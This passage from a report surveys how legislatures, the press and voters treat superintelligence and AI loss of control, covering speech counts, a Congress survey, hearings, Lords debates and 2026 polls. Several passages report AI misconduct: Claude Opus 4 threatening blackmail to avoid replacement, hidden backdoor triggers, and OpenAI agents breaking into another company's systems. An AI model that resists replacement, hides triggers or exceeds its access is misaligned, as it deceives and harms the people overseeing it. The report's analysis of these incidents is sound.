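| AI and related technology | 1.06% | 1.70% |
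| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI, but not work | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of AI speeches that concern work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI made up 1.70% of all speeches in early 2026, so about 0.57% of all speeches, or one in 174, dealt with AI and work. That is three times the share in 2023. Speeches about AI and work account for 0.38 of the 0.64 percentage point rise in the share of speeches about AI, or about 60%.

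These figures do not show how often anyone talked about superintelligence, because Chueri and Törnberg had no category for it. It could appear in either of the table's last two rows, since a speech about machines that replace every worker is about both subjects. The figures give only an upper limit. Even if a quarter of the AI speeches in 2026 concerned superintelligence, which would be surprising, that would be about one in 235 of all speeches, and the real share could be close to zero. The study also counted only speeches in full sittings of lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, which excludes debates in the House of Lords and evidence to committees.

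The AI Index is even less informative on this point, because it counts a member who praises a hospital's AI scanner the same way as a member who fears extinction. Its totals also seem to measure something other than speeches. The 19,411 speeches in 33 parliaments come to roughly 5,800 a year, three times the AI Index's 2024 total, even though the AI Index covers more than twice as many countries. The speech count's wider list of search words explains some of the difference. Both sources show growing attention, but their totals are not comparable.

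A small share of speeches does not prove that parliaments neglect the subject either, because they also have to discuss taxes, hospitals and wars, and an important subject may not need many speeches. A count of speeches about nuclear weapons or pandemics in the same parliaments would be a useful comparison.

Like the automation debates of the 1960s, the speeches about work focused on lost jobs and income, which made up 53% of what speakers said about threats. But the American commission of 1966 had proposed a minimum income and public jobs, and hardly anyone now proposes anything similar. Compensation for workers accounted for 2.3% of the responses speakers suggested, against 55.2% for investment in AI and help with adopting it, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, and 20.6% for training. Much of the regulation was unrelated to powerful machines, and the largest part, 36%, was about copyright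 and protecting the creative industries and the media.

Radical left parties usually described AI as a threat to work, while right-wing parties, including the radical right, usually described it as an opportunity. Governing parties were also more favourable towards AI than opposition parties. This might help explain why opposition politicians and backbenchers raise the dangers more readily than ministers do, though a party's views on AI and work may not match its views on superintelligence.

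The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI, but has no newer count of mentions. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then jumped to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 102 in 2025. The largest subjects were general AI governance, with 113 witnesses over the whole period, and national security and defence, with 74. The report has no category for superintelligence or loss of control, and a witness who talked about them could be counted under either of these two subjects.

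Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress that sat in 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%. This only partly supports Leach's complaint about the Senate hearings in which Helen Toner testified, because the share from a mixed group that includes charities and campaigners also rose, from 26% to 38%.

### The survey of Congress

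*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post apparently from around the start of 2026, describes an attempt to find out what every member of Congress thinks about AGI. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. A second model, GPT-4o, then gave each member separate scores from 0 to 100 for how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

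The author concluded that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI of any kind from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total. Most of the others who talked about AI were thinking about China.

The post lists 21 members of Congress, about 4% of the 535. Ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans, and one, Bernie Sanders, is an independent. Seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, are only or mainly concerned about losing a race to China. The other 14 had expressed some concern about safety, though the author qualifies several of these entries with words such as "somewhat" or "maybe". So belief in AGI is evenly split between the parties, but concern about its safety leans towards the Democrats.

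The author acknowledged that the survey's scores are noisy, that AI wrote much of the code, and that only some of the results were checked. Those checks found few invented quotations and at least one small error. No second model verified the first one's research. The post doesn't clearly state what score a member needed to count as taking AGI seriously. A reader who works in politics added that members' statements often differ from their votes, because any bill has flaws that give a worried member an excuse to oppose it.

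The survey also missed Representative Ritchie Torres, who told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States and China were in a race for artificial superintelligence, and that whichever reached it first would probably be the superpower of the century. Since the method missed such a plain statement in the record of a public hearing, 20 is probably too low, and some of the 151 may have said more than Claude found. But the survey's broad finding would hold even if the true number were twice as high, because more than nine in ten members would still not be on the list.

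### The House hearing of June 2025

Torres was speaking to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which deals with competition between the United States and the CCP. The transcript of its hearing on 25 June 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is among the best records of what American politicians say about superintelligence when they discuss it at length. It covers an hour and forty minutes and three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

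Of the 14 members who spoke, four raised the possibility that people might lose control of AI, and all but two talked about China or the race to beat it. The worry about China is that the wrong people will control AI, which is nearly the opposite of nobody controlling it. Someone who mainly worries about China has a reason to build AI faster, which makes losing control more likely if speed leaves less time for testing.

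Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a rogue AI army that had broken free of human control. Within a minute, he was warning that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it for surveillance and repression. But China could not use its AGI to spy on anyone if it had lost control of it. He also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to that effect.

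Beall distinguished most clearly between competition with China and the race towards superintelligence. He told the committee that the United States was in both. He called the first, a contest for commercial, military and political advantage, an ancient game played with new pieces, and described the second as "humanity against time". He wanted a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

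Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an experiment at Anthropic. The company had told its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company, then let it read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, whereas nobody would learn of the same behaviour in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Dunn was unsure he felt much better after Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown that someone could build such a hidden trigger into a system, and that it was very hard to find.

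Clark's first answer was not very reassuring either. Publishing an experiment warns people of a danger without removing it, and 13 months later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Clark also had a commercial interest in reassuring Dunn, though he volunteered the blackmail example and said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests.

Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development, which is the first step of Good's intelligence explosion. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Moran then asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when any country's AGI can build its own successors. Moran agreed, and ended by repeating that the United States had to win the race.

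Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. Her question treated China as a potential fellow victim as well as a rival. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and nobody discussed the question.

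Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to conflict and asked how much ground the United States might lose in the race by working on safety. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have seat belts and airbags. Mahnken said that too much concern for safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Clark's comparison works for faults that customers notice, but less well for a danger that falls mainly on people who never bought the product, because a company earns little by protecting them.

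Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, said the hearing showed a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. It acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking and that the focus was on beating China. One of its main examples is also misleading. It quotes Johnson saying that the hearing had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but omits his explanation. In the transcript, he goes on to talk about the consequences of losing the race and concludes, "We have got to win."

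The committee exists to deal with China, so its hearing makes Congress as a whole seem to think about the rivalry more than it does. The survey of Congress does not have this bias, and it also suggests that members have the rivalry in mind.

### Evidence to the human rights committee

Six members of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is drawn from both Houses, heard two American professors on 17 December 2025. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), shows that the members were curious about the subject but had little background in it.

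Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked the witnesses to rate from one to ten how worried they were about superintelligence as a threat to the right to life. He had been sent a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but had read only the introduction and had never heard of its co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered eleven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, answered four or five, but told the members they should still listen to people who were more worried than he was.

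Yampolskiy thought AI would be able to do any job a person can do on a computer between 2027 and 2030, and put the chance at about 90%. He based the dates on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and said they depended on the definition of AGI. He then argued that such systems would very likely improve themselves, that this would produce superintelligence, and that people could no more anticipate its actions than squirrels can anticipate ours. Each step was less certain than the one before, and the members did not ask him how likely each was.

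Mollick gave a good reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction. In 2022, some of the world's best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it an 8% chance. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The members therefore had some reason not to dismiss Yampolskiy's dates as science fiction, although one surprise does not show that forecasters are always too cautious.

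The choice of witnesses limited what the committee could learn. Yampolskiy is near the pessimistic end of his field, and Mollick said repeatedly that he lacked the knowledge to measure the risk of superintelligence. Nobody with technical expertise argued the other side, as Thorstad has done about power-seeking or Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, about language models. A member could easily have concluded that experts disagree only about how serious the danger is.

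### The Lords debates of January and February 2026

Members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence three times in nine days. On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government how it planned to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to the House of Lords record, he quoted warnings about loss of control from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, and the government's own AI Security Institute. British officials had therefore already discussed the danger, and Hunt was asking ministers to act on their warnings.

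Three days later he opened a short debate on an international moratorium. Ten members spoke before the minister replied, most of them for about four minutes each. Hunt and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its help. The debate was less one-sided than that might suggest:

- Five wanted a moratorium or a conditional ban: Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford.
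- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would stand in the way.
- Four were against one or doubted that it could work: Lord Tarassenko, Lord Patel, Lord Markham and Lord Stevenson.

Nearly all the speakers accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, but disagreed mainly about whether anyone could enforce a halt. Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed arms treaties during the Cold War and later banned chemical weapons. Markham, a Conservative, replied that even nuclear weapons had spread, although they need enriched uranium and large, visible installations. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while Britain held back.

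Markham's comparison is weak for the systems that companies train today. Training one takes an enormous data centre, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few firms can make, so al-Qaeda could not do it in secret. His argument would be much stronger if the cost of training fell far enough, or if someone stole a finished system. He also argued mostly against a unilateral moratorium, while Hunt had asked for an international one.

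Tarassenko, an engineer, also considered a moratorium unenforceable. He gave the clearest account of the subject, using a Google DeepMind scale that rates narrow and general systems separately. Its five levels run from the ability of an unskilled person to that of a system that outperforms everyone. On this scale, a program that predicts protein shapes is already superhuman at that one task, while general AI was still at the first level. Whether superintelligence was five years away or fifty, he wanted an expert commission on it and, more urgently, a consultation on rules for the next generation of general systems.

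Several speakers supported their case with historical precedents that were not quite accurate. Hunt told the House that Warnock's committee had helped set a standard for IVF long before science made it possible. The committee began work four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF. The precedent holds only for the 14-day limit on embryo research, which Warnock proposed before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Clement-Jones said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, within two years. The treaty came into force quickly, but the last countries did not join until 2009. Both precedents still show that governments can set limits in time, though they acted more slowly and with more evidence of harm than the speakers implied.

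The bishop described the blackmail experiment as an early example of "super AI", but Claude Opus 4 was an ordinary commercial model, which is why its behaviour was worrying. The experiment also came up before the House committee in Washington and in Yampolskiy's evidence to the human rights committee. Politicians seem to find one concrete example easier to discuss than an argument about machines that do not exist yet.

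Speakers hardly mentioned rivalry with China. Foster cited a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that used Anthropic's AI, and Hunt named China among the countries that had no interest in losing control of their military systems. The contrast with Washington is partly due to the topic of the debate, and probably also to Britain having less reason to talk about winning a race it cannot expect to win.

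On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive (House of Lords, 2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years, a stronger claim than he had made. Lord Ranger then said that most experts predicted it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Neither Leong nor Ranger named any experts, and nobody tried to reconcile the dates.

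Eight days earlier another minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told the House that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable. The two answers are consistent, but neither included the government's own estimate.

Most of the questions that followed Berger's on 3 February were about other subjects. Ranger asked how small AI companies could win government contracts, Baroness Ritchie asked about workers who feared for their jobs, and Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify a European convention on AI and human rights. Only Tarassenko, who repeated his call for a commission, stayed close to Berger's question.

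By the four tests, members of the Lords had plainly mentioned the subject and held views on it, but it is much less clear whether they treated it as a priority. They do not face elections and can take up unusual causes with little risk, so their interest is weak evidence of interest in the House of Commons.

### Other countries

Outside Britain and the United States, the best evidence concerns AI and work. Of the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, those of Taiwan and Singapore gave the largest share of their speeches to this subject. Members in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the most likely to describe AI as a threat to workers, while those in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States mostly described it as an opportunity. Where politicians often talk about AI, they may therefore mainly want more of it, as Singapore's economic strategy suggests. These figures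 do not show that the parliaments have discussed machines that exceed people.

China, the country American politicians mention most, is not among the 33. It signed the declaration at Rishi Sunak's summit in 2023, in which governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and raised the problem of controlling it. Mahnken therefore went too far when he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that he suspected there was no parallel conversation in China about the risks of AI. The signature does not show how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger in private, but it is stronger evidence of interest than Beall's recollection that a book about machine learning was on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a televised speech in 2018.

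## What the press and the public say, and how much weight voters give the issue

Newspapers occasionally wrote about losing control of AI before most legislators took an interest. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears it expressed, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control over powerful systems.

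The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after a slump in the field began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

The tripling is based on small numbers. The workers found 231 mentions of the fear of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles annually. Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of its three readers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one paragraph in five did not express it. With the same error rate, the true number for loss of control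 would be nearer 190. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed the errors, but also 41% of the genuine cases.

For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles. Just 40 of the articles published between 1956 and 1986 mention AI, the first in 1977. This fits I. J. Good's complaint that people seldom raised the subject outside science fiction. But a search for "AI" and "robot" would miss an article about "thinking machines" or "electronic brains", as many journalists called computers when Turing and Wiener were giving their talks.

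The rise in 2009 came five years before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and six before the Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI. Fast and Horvitz consider its cause unclear, but note that it followed progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. An article from that year describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he was measuring a debate he had helped start. Established scientists could get the subject onto a front page before today's chatbots existed, but legislators did little about it.

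Newspaper coverage is a poor measure of public opinion, so Fast and Horvitz also used the workers' labels to train a program to recognise the fear in comments on the discussion site Reddit. They found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015. Reddit's users were younger and keener on technology than most people, so the result suggests that the fear had spread beyond journalists, but not that the general public shared it.

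Polls cover the incidents of 2026, but the *New York Times* data end in 2016 and the Swedish study of opinion pages ends in October 2023.

### The six-country poll of September 2026

The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Participants chose between two statements, one roughly that AI is already good enough and its development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other that development should continue because it would bring significant benefits.

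According to a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% of people chose a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany.

A pause was therefore the most popular answer everywhere, but not clearly a majority view anywhere. Even the British figure is within the 2.2-point margin of error of half. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) correctly describes the results as relative majorities, the largest share but not necessarily more than half. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* instead reports a majority for a pause. The lead over continuing is real, though. Even if the country with the least support for a pause also had the most support for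 continuing, the gap there would be about five points.

Public First also asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average across the countries, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The share of Americans who think AI could destroy humanity depends heavily on whether those who see a "moderate" risk are counted. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that 17% of the 2,064 Americans surveyed thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico, as quoted by Common Dreams, added these together and wrote that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Without the moderate group, the total is 37%. Respondents may also have understood "moderate"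 differently, with one person meaning a risk of one in a hundred and another one in three.

Americans were less divided by party on this than on most political issues. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and voters on the left by 58% to 28%. Almost half of Trump's voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In several of the countries surveyed, by contrast, the most common answer was that falling behind would be acceptable if it made development safer and more responsible.

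Public First began its interviews just after that month's resignation and call for slower development at Anthropic, so the poll may have measured concern at a peak. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings in the news.

But worry was growing before that September. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 63% of American voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

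Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. This conflicts less with Politico's poll than it seems to, because people can like the AI they have and still not want a much more powerful one. Americans combine the two attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes them as optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development but not stopping it.

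### How the question changes the answer

Americans' support for caution varies by more than 30 percentage points across polls about slowing AI. Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded, but some comes from when the polls were taken and whether they surveyed all adults or only registered voters.

In the Fox News survey, voters chose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, which is unsurprising because few people oppose being careful. A voter could choose it without wanting any company to stop anything. Politico's question was harder, because it set the risks against significant benefits that would be lost in a pause, and people could say they did not know.

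*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) introduces a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The survey asked about the speed of AI development, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without having a view on what the government should do about it.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". That wording makes opposing a pause sound reckless.

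The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over such a system. This is the most relevant question of the group because it names and defines superintelligence. But a definition that mentions strategy and persuasion may sound slightly sinister, and one that mentioned curing diseases would probably have drawn less opposition.

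| Survey of Americans | What people judged | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach or rapid progress | About 80% for care |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast" |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
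| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% for a pause |

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. A person can consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but it seems more likely that many people agreed with whatever sounded safe. If so, the survey is good evidence that people are uneasy, but not of which policy they want.

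Questions about extinction vary in the same way. In a poll from early summer, 27% of American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Politico reported that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. News events between the first poll and the others may have changed some answers, but a person who thinks the chance is 3% could consistently say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that she is concerned.

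A newspaper can report that a quarter of Americans fear extinction, or that three-quarters do, and cite a genuine poll for either figure. People who claim that the public has demanded a ban tend to pick the larger numbers, as do people who want to show that the industry has frightened everyone for its own benefit.

### Opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Some people will answer a question even if they have never thought about it. In an American experiment from the late 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. They guessed from the name what the law might do and said how they felt about that sort of thing, so they were probably not lying. Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions.

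Superintelligence does not exist either, although people have at least heard stories about it. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about its poll, he brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A respondent who knows the subject only from this film can answer a pollster sincerely, but a good article or a persuasive neighbour might change that answer within a day.

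Many people seem not to have connected their fear of future machines with their view of present ones. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans still believe AI is worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, from driving to giving medical advice, though the share who think so has fallen for several tasks. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, few people thought that AI matching human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Most respondents therefore reject Good's intelligence explosion, or at least its speed. Their doubt may be reasonable, or it may come from the habit of underestimating exponential growth.

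Politico's poll let people answer that they did not know whether to pause or continue, and 22% of Americans did so. The figure was 16% among Trump's voters and 13% among voters on the left, so it must have been higher than 22% among everyone else. Many of those people did not vote in 2024, and politicians have the least reason to court them.

The direction of opinion is still well established, though no particular percentage is. If people held only pseudo-opinions, different wording should easily reverse them, but every poll that offered Americans a choice between speed and caution found more support for caution, whether a conservative broadcaster, a political news site or a campaign group commissioned it. People can also object to what a technology's makers say they plan to do with it without knowing how it works.

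The polls also suggest that the public has views on the matter even though Congress has hardly discussed it, and the public's priorities seem to differ from those of Congress. Members of Congress who talk about AGI mostly talk about the race with China. In the AP-NORC survey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

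### What people put first

People who are asked about one danger at a time can call all of them important. A survey can measure salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, only if it asks them to rank issues or choose between them.

The opinion magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% considered human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters considered extinction likely and did not name AI as one of those issues.

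That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also treated AI as a priority, or roughly 7% of everyone who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, about 5% treated AI as a priority. Rounding makes these shares uncertain by a point or two, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems, oddly, to make a voter barely more likely to treat it as a priority.

Indifference is one possible explanation, but not the most convincing. Some voters probably expect extinction to come long after they die. Others may have been expressing a dislike of AI rather than answering literally. Theusch gave another reason when he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People often leave out problems they think no election will solve, and choose prices or healthcare because they believe a different government would handle these differently.

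GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third included the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. The poll doesn't measure how people vote, since if it did, AI would already be one of the main issues in world politics.

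But the question asked people about the future. A voter can expect AI to be a serious problem by 2031 and still choose a candidate this year because of high rent. The survey covered many countries besides the United States, and its term "AI development" includes job losses, fake videos and everything else people dislike about AI. GZERO Media's figure is good evidence that people expect the subject to become important, but weaker evidence that it already affects elections.

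Neither poll covers the period after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The September polls show a great deal of worry, but the pollsters asked about AI alone and did not have respondents weigh it against other concerns, such as the cost of living. The AP-NORC result on human control, for example, does not show how highly voters rank AI among their concerns.

### Which fears move people

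Trippenbach and his colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for the fears that might lead people to act on their opinions. They reported in a 2025 paper that AI ranked low among people's worries and that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". Extinction was also the weakest theme in their message tests.

The result is more credible in one respect because the researchers want the public to take AI seriously and would have liked the most serious danger to persuade people. They suggest it doesn't because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and cannot see where they would fit into a story about the end of the world. Their search data are less useful, because a frightened person might just as easily search for "will AI kill us" or the name of the latest model.

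Later evidence mostly supports them. The Argument's 6% shows that AI was still a low priority for American voters in the early summer of 2026, even though newspapers wrote about it constantly that year. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of his university's September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Theusch knew about killer robots from a film, but he said his main concern was that he might lose his own job, and he described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day.

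The AP-NORC survey complicates this slightly, since people wanted the government to keep AI under human control about as much as they wanted it to protect workers. But "human control" could mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over, or just having a person to talk to when a computer rejects a loan application.

Data centres may do more than any of these fears to make AI an election issue. About 60% of American voters support limits on new ones, with little difference between the parties, according to an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49% of Americans oppose construction in their own area, including 31% who strongly oppose it. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections.

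A data centre is built in a particular place, it may raise neighbours' electricity bills, and a local council can refuse to allow it. The dispute over data centres therefore resembles the one over Harvard's laboratory in 1976 much more than an argument about whether machines will one day surpass human intelligence. Most opponents of data centres are not trying to prevent superintelligence. But training advanced AI takes enormous numbers of chips in very large buildings, so voters who care only about water and electricity could still slow it down.

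A claim that AI has become a political priority may rest on issues other than machines that exceed people. If a candidate wins by opposing a data centre, for example, the voters have given AI some weight but have not necessarily expressed a view on such machines.

### Whether opinion can affect a vote

Mousicos wrote a few days before the midterms that fear of AI could influence the results. The Bryson Gillette survey alone does not support that. An issue changes votes only if people care about it and think one candidate would handle it better, and in the autumn of 2026 voters mostly saw no such difference between candidates on AI.

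The AP-NORC survey found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject. In most districts, an American who wanted slower development had no obvious way to vote for it, because the candidates might both have opposed it or neither might have mentioned it.

Voters disagree about who should oversee AI, even though eight in ten want a careful approach. In the Fox News survey, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. The industry's lead is awkward for critics who say that the companies already have too much influence over the rules.

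Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, argued that concern about AI crossed party lines, that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do, and that either party could gain by convincing people that it had the right approach. This is plausible, because voters who have no party line to follow may be easier to win over. For the same reason, opinion could divide quickly. If one party adopts a pause as its policy, many supporters of the other may come to oppose it, which would widen the fairly small gap between Trump's voters and the left.

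Politicians could also conclude that doing nothing is politically safe. If 58% of voters oppose superintelligence but almost none would change their vote over it, a member of Congress risks little by ignoring them and may lose a good deal by annoying a company that spends on campaigns.

### Polls and panels

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute said that nobody should develop superintelligence without strong public support. According to polls so far, that support does not exist. But a poll is a crude way to decide such a question, because most respondents get a sentence of explanation and a few seconds to answer.

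A citizens' panel gives a small group of ordinary people time to learn about a subject and question experts before reaching a view. The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA and the 77 recruits in *GM Nation?* both reached views that no single poll question would have captured.

A panel on superintelligence would have the same value only if its organisers picked the members by lot and let them hear from people who disagree about the basic facts. A panel that heard only the witnesses who spoke to Parliament's human rights committee in December 2025 would probably end up more frightened than when it started. The members would also need a specific decision to make, as the Cambridge board did, such as whether companies should need a licence to train a system above a certain size.

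## Whether the debate has changed decisions

Governments can respond to warnings about advanced AI in four ways. They can talk about the danger, collect voluntary commitments from companies, pass binding rules on how companies develop and release their systems, or limit what anyone may build. A company could obey every rule on testing and reporting and still build a machine far more capable than people. By early December 2026, governments had discussed the danger at length, collected many voluntary commitments and passed a few binding rules, but no country with a leading AI company had set a legal limit on how capable a system may be.

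### Summits and promises

Rishi Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, which committed none of them to a particular law. The summit's most lasting result was the creation of institutes staffed by experts. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, and the United States set up its own institute.

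Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that no British law obliges companies to cooperate with the British institute. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's.

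At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks within limits they would set themselves. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of a third summit, in Paris.

The accord that President Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026 is also voluntary. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. An outside auditor may find a problem that a company missed or preferred to ignore, but the company can legally disregard the finding.

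A few days before the accord, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country's companies may build.

### Binding rules

In August 2025, the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess several risks, including loss of control. European regulation therefore addresses the danger that Good and Wiener described by requiring companies to manage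 it while allowing them to keep building the models.

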